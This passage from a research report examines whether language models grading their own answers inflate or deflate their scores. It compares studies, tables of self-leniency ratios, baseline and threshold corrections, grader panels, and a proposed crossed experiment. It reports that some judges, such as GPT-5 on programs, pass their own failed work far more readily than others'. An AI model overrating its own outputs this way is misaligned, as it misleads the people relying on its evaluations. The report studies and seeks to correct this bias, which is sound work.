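A larger Llama model, Llama 3.1 70B, also appears to deflate its own scores. In Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, four models wrote summaries in English and Chinese, then graded their own and each other's. Llama 3.1 70B scored its summaries lower than the other three models did, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own higher than the others did. But the study subtracts the peers' average score from the model's own score, so a judge that is strict with everyone also gets a negative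 result.

In the same study's human labels, Llama's English summaries averaged 68.0% across faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, below those of the other three models (71.4% to 74.6%). The low scores Llama gave its own summaries may therefore have been partly accurate. Min and colleagues didn't compare the self-scores with these labels to check whether the self-scores were too low.

Pombal and colleagues' study of requirement-by-requirement grading suggests that whether a judge inflates or deflates the grades of its own answers depends more on the task than on the model. Their ratio is above 1 when a judge is more lenient with its own failures than with those of unrelated models, and below 1 when it is harder on its own.

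| Judge | Ratio on programs | Ratio on medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.12 |

The two Claude models and Llama 4 Scout were more lenient with their own failed programs but not with their own wrong medical answers. Qwen3 235B showed the opposite pattern, although its ratio on programs is too uncertain to distinguish from 1. A fixed tendency for models to overrate or underrate their own work wouldn't change direction between tasks like this.

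The ratio and the scores can also show different biases. After Pombal and colleagues subtracted each judge's average error on the medical answers, Llama 4 Scout's score for itself was 2.6 points out of 100 too high, despite its ratio of 0.80. The ratio counts only unmet requirements that a judge marks as met, while the score also depends on met requirements that it marks as unmet and on each requirement's weight.

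The self-specific error in those medical scores averages about 1.4 points across all twelve judges, and is positive for seven and negative for five. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many. Gemma's figure again looks partly like compression, since Gemma also underrated GPT-5's answers by 12.5 points.

These scores also show that the peers' average can be a poor measure of quality. Many of the smaller judges underrated GPT-5. If Pombal and colleagues had also subtracted each answering model's mean, as in the eleven-judge grid, GPT-5's bonus would have grown from 4.6 to 8.4 points, and the extra 3.8 points would have come from the other judges' errors. Pombal and colleagues' own reference is also imperfect, because it is a vote among five large models.

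These studies used different tasks and scales but found similar self-specific errors, typically around 1 to 3 points out of 100. Errors of that size can change the order of closely matched models, but they are far too small to explain why a model would pass or fail nearly everything it writes.

### The problem of hard questions

Researchers often look for self-preference in cases where a judge's own answer is wrong and it still picks that answer over a better one. But these are questions the judge couldn't answer, so it may judge them badly whoever wrote the answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests this possibility with a baseline:

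1. Find questions where the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's.
2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measure the vote again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

The correction isolates the judge's extra preference for its own bad answer over another model's. The paper applies it to four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 queries. Only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant, and the average measured effect fell by 89.6%.

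That second figure exaggerates how much self-preference the baseline removed. A judge that chooses at random votes for its own wrong answer 50% of the time. Subtracting the baseline takes this to zero, which counts as a 100% reduction even though the judge never favoured itself. A negative result counts as a reduction of more than 100%. The excess that remains after subtraction is a better measure of self-preference.

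| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for others' worse answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

GPT-4's result is striking because the most influential early evidence for self-preference came from news summaries like these. When GPT-4's own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 was much less likely to vote for it than for another model's worse summary. But the sample has only 104 such summaries, and another model, GPT-5.2, judged which ones were worse. The Qwen figure is based on only 20 wrong answers.

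The three Llama models in the table also differ greatly on the same test. The 3B model voted against its own wrong answers, while the 70B model strongly favoured them. This makes it harder to attribute the negative results for other Llama models to a family trait.

The baseline controls for the question but not for the particular mistake. Suppose the judge answered B on a multiple-choice question, another model answered C, and the correct answer is D. The judge will be more willing to vote for B than for C, whoever wrote it, because it still thinks B is right. That would count as self-preference here, but the repeated-mistake view predicts exactly this behavior.

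The results by subject fit this explanation, because a judge rereading its own answer can catch a calculation slip more easily than a false belief. On mathematics problems, only 2 of 11 judges kept a statistically significant preference for their own wrong answers, compared with 7 of 11 on MMLU. A test could separate favouritism from shared error by replacing the judge's answer with another model's answer that contains the same mistake.

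Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty differently, grouping programs by how often all twelve judges graded them correctly and recalculating the ratios within each group. If difficulty alone had caused the effect, every ratio should have fallen to about 1. GPT-OSS 120B's ratio did fall, from 6.0 overall to 1.1 among the hardest programs, but GPT-5's was still 13.7 among the hardest and 7.4 in a much easier group. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the self-preference, and repeated mistakes could account for some of the rest.

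A small experiment from June 2026 held both the question and the mistake fixed. Models wrote texts to follow certain instructions, and a program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit, either in the conversation where it had written the draft or in a new one that presented the draft neutrally. If models defended their own work, they would reject more good edits in the original conversation than in the new one.

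In 85 comparisons across four model families, models rejected good edits to their own drafts 5.1 points less often than fresh readers did, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.9 points less often to 2.7 points more often. Any defensiveness about their own drafts is therefore probably small, though models could be noticeably more critical of those drafts than fresh readers are. Judging edits also differs from grading, because a model may accept an improvement to a draft that it would have passed anyway.

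### Moving the threshold

Corrections provide further evidence because each one targets a particular cause. If a model is simply too lenient or too strict, changing the passing score should be enough to fix the bias. A developer has the model score a set of answers already known to be right or wrong, then sets the cutoff so that the share of answers that pass equals the share that are correct.

The lenient and strict graders in this report's first table show how well this can work. Both had a d′ of about 1.6 and graded a model that was 60% accurate.

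| Grader | Bias before (points) | Agreement before | Bias after | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, with some skill | +17 | 77% | 0 | 80% |
| Strict, with some skill | −28 | 68% | 0 | 80% |
| Same score for every answer | +40 | 60% | 0 | 52% |

After the correction, the first two graders are identical, and each passes about 83% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones.

The third grader gives every answer the same score, so a cutoff can only pass all the answers or none. Passing a random 60% would remove its inflation but leave the grades useless. In general, if a grader passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, the two rates stay equal at every threshold. A better threshold would hardly help graders that tell right answers from wrong ones as poorly as the small models in *Grad Detect*.

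A grader that always writes "correct" may still be fixable, because the probabilities behind its verdicts may separate right answers from wrong ones. P(True) is therefore worth checking before deciding that the grader has collapsed.

A threshold correction can also help to identify the cause. The developer would set the cutoff using other models' answers and then apply it to the grader's own:

- If the bias on its own answers disappears too, the problem was general severity.
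- If its own answers still pass too often but the scores separate right from wrong equally well for both sets, the model applies a laxer standard to itself.
- If the scores separate right from wrong less well for its own answers, the model is probably repeating its mistakes.

The two sets of answers need similar accuracy, since the same threshold can produce different biases on easy and hard tasks. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a related correction, subtracting the estimated self-bias and family bias from a judge's ratings. This is risky because their estimates varied with the quality being rated and the task.

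### Changing the context or the grader

Grading an answer in a new conversation removes the signs of ownership but leaves the model's knowledge and general severity unchanged, so any improvement supports the ownership view. In the chat-template experiment, presenting answers as the user's removed only part of the inflation, and the revision test found no benefit from a fresh reader. Starting a new conversation is an easy precaution, but it can't catch errors that come from mistakes in the model's knowledge.

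Switching to a grader from another model family changes the grader's knowledge, style and severity at once, so if grading improves, we can't tell which change mattered. Lu and colleagues found that cross-family verifiers caught more errors, but replacing a lenient grader with a stricter one would have a similar effect.

A panel of graders limits the influence of any one of them. If a model belongs to a panel of five that votes on its answer, its vote decides the result only when the other four split evenly. On instruction-following tasks, Pombal and colleagues found that such a panel, with one judge from each of five model families, was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Including good judges mattered more than mixing families, which suggests that shared family traits are not the main problem.

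In the image study by Sai Teja and colleagues, the majority vote of all eleven judges matched human verdicts on 96.0% of 400 conversations, while the best single judge matched 92.5%. A majority can still be wrong when most judges share an error, and judges from the same model family will share more errors.

### Repeated and staged checks

Averaging repeated runs of the same check removes only the random variation between runs. Staged checking instead uses a series of different checks, such as one for the facts, one for the calculations and one for whether the answer addresses the question, and accepts an answer only if it passes them all.

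Requiring an answer to pass every one of several checks can deflate grades even if each check is lenient. If a check passes 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, using it alone inflates the grade of a model with 60% accuracy by 17 points. With three such checks whose errors are independent, about 86% of right answers and 12.5% of wrong ones pass all three, which deflates the grade by about 4 points. With ten, only 60% of right answers pass, and the deflation is about 24 points.

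When one model performs all the checks, the errors are rarely independent, because an answer based on the model's false belief may pass every check. Comparing the share of wrong answers that pass every check with the 12.5% expected if the checks were independent would show how much their errors overlap.

Asking a model to reason before its verdict has had mixed effects on self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. But the benefit was inconsistent when measured against the baseline in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, and the preference often grew in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that longer reasoning didn't reduce self-preference on instruction-following tasks. Reasoning may not add an independent check, since it may also give a model more chances to argue for what it already believes.

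### An experiment that crosses the causes

Most of the studies so far change one or two of these factors, and no two use the same answers. A single experiment could vary them together on a fixed set of answers:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| True author | The grader, a sibling model, an unrelated model |
| Position | The assistant's turn, the user's turn |
| Difficulty | Questions the grader usually gets right, questions it usually gets wrong |
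| Verdict wording | "Is this answer correct?", "Is this answer wrong?" |
| Repetition | Ten gradings of each version |

The answers would need an objective key, and each group would need many right and many wrong answers. Where possible, the researchers would match wrong answers by content, so that the grader's "Sydney" is compared with another model's "Sydney" rather than its "Melbourne". They would also have to write the prompts so that only the turn changed between the two positions, which was not the case in parts of the chat-template experiment.

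An error that is the same for every author and position would support the general-habit view, and the reversed question would show whether it comes from the word "yes" or from a lax standard. A gap between positions for the same text would measure the effect of apparent ownership. If the grader passed more of its own mistakes than other models' in the same position, but the gap disappeared when the mistakes were matched, the cause would be repeated error. If the gap remained, that would point to recognition or a familiar style. The ten repetitions would separate errors that recur on an answer from random variation between runs.

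The experiment would have to be large because the self-specific effect seems to be small. For a grader like the lenient one above, the error on a single answer has a standard deviation of about 0.45. With about 2,300 answers from each of two authors, the margin of error on the difference between their average errors would be 2.6 points, as large as the average effect in the eleven-judge grid. We should therefore expect smaller studies to disagree about the sign of the effect. Grading the same text in both positions requires fewer answers because each answer serves as its own control.

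With 2,400 answers from each of the three authors, half of them to hard questions, the full design would require 288,000 gradings per model, about a sixth of the number of verdicts in the image study. To test the training view, researchers could have saved versions of an open model grade the same answers, using versions from before instruction tuning, after it, and after reinforcement learning. Because the answers would stay the same, any change in the grades would come from the grader rather than from answer quality.
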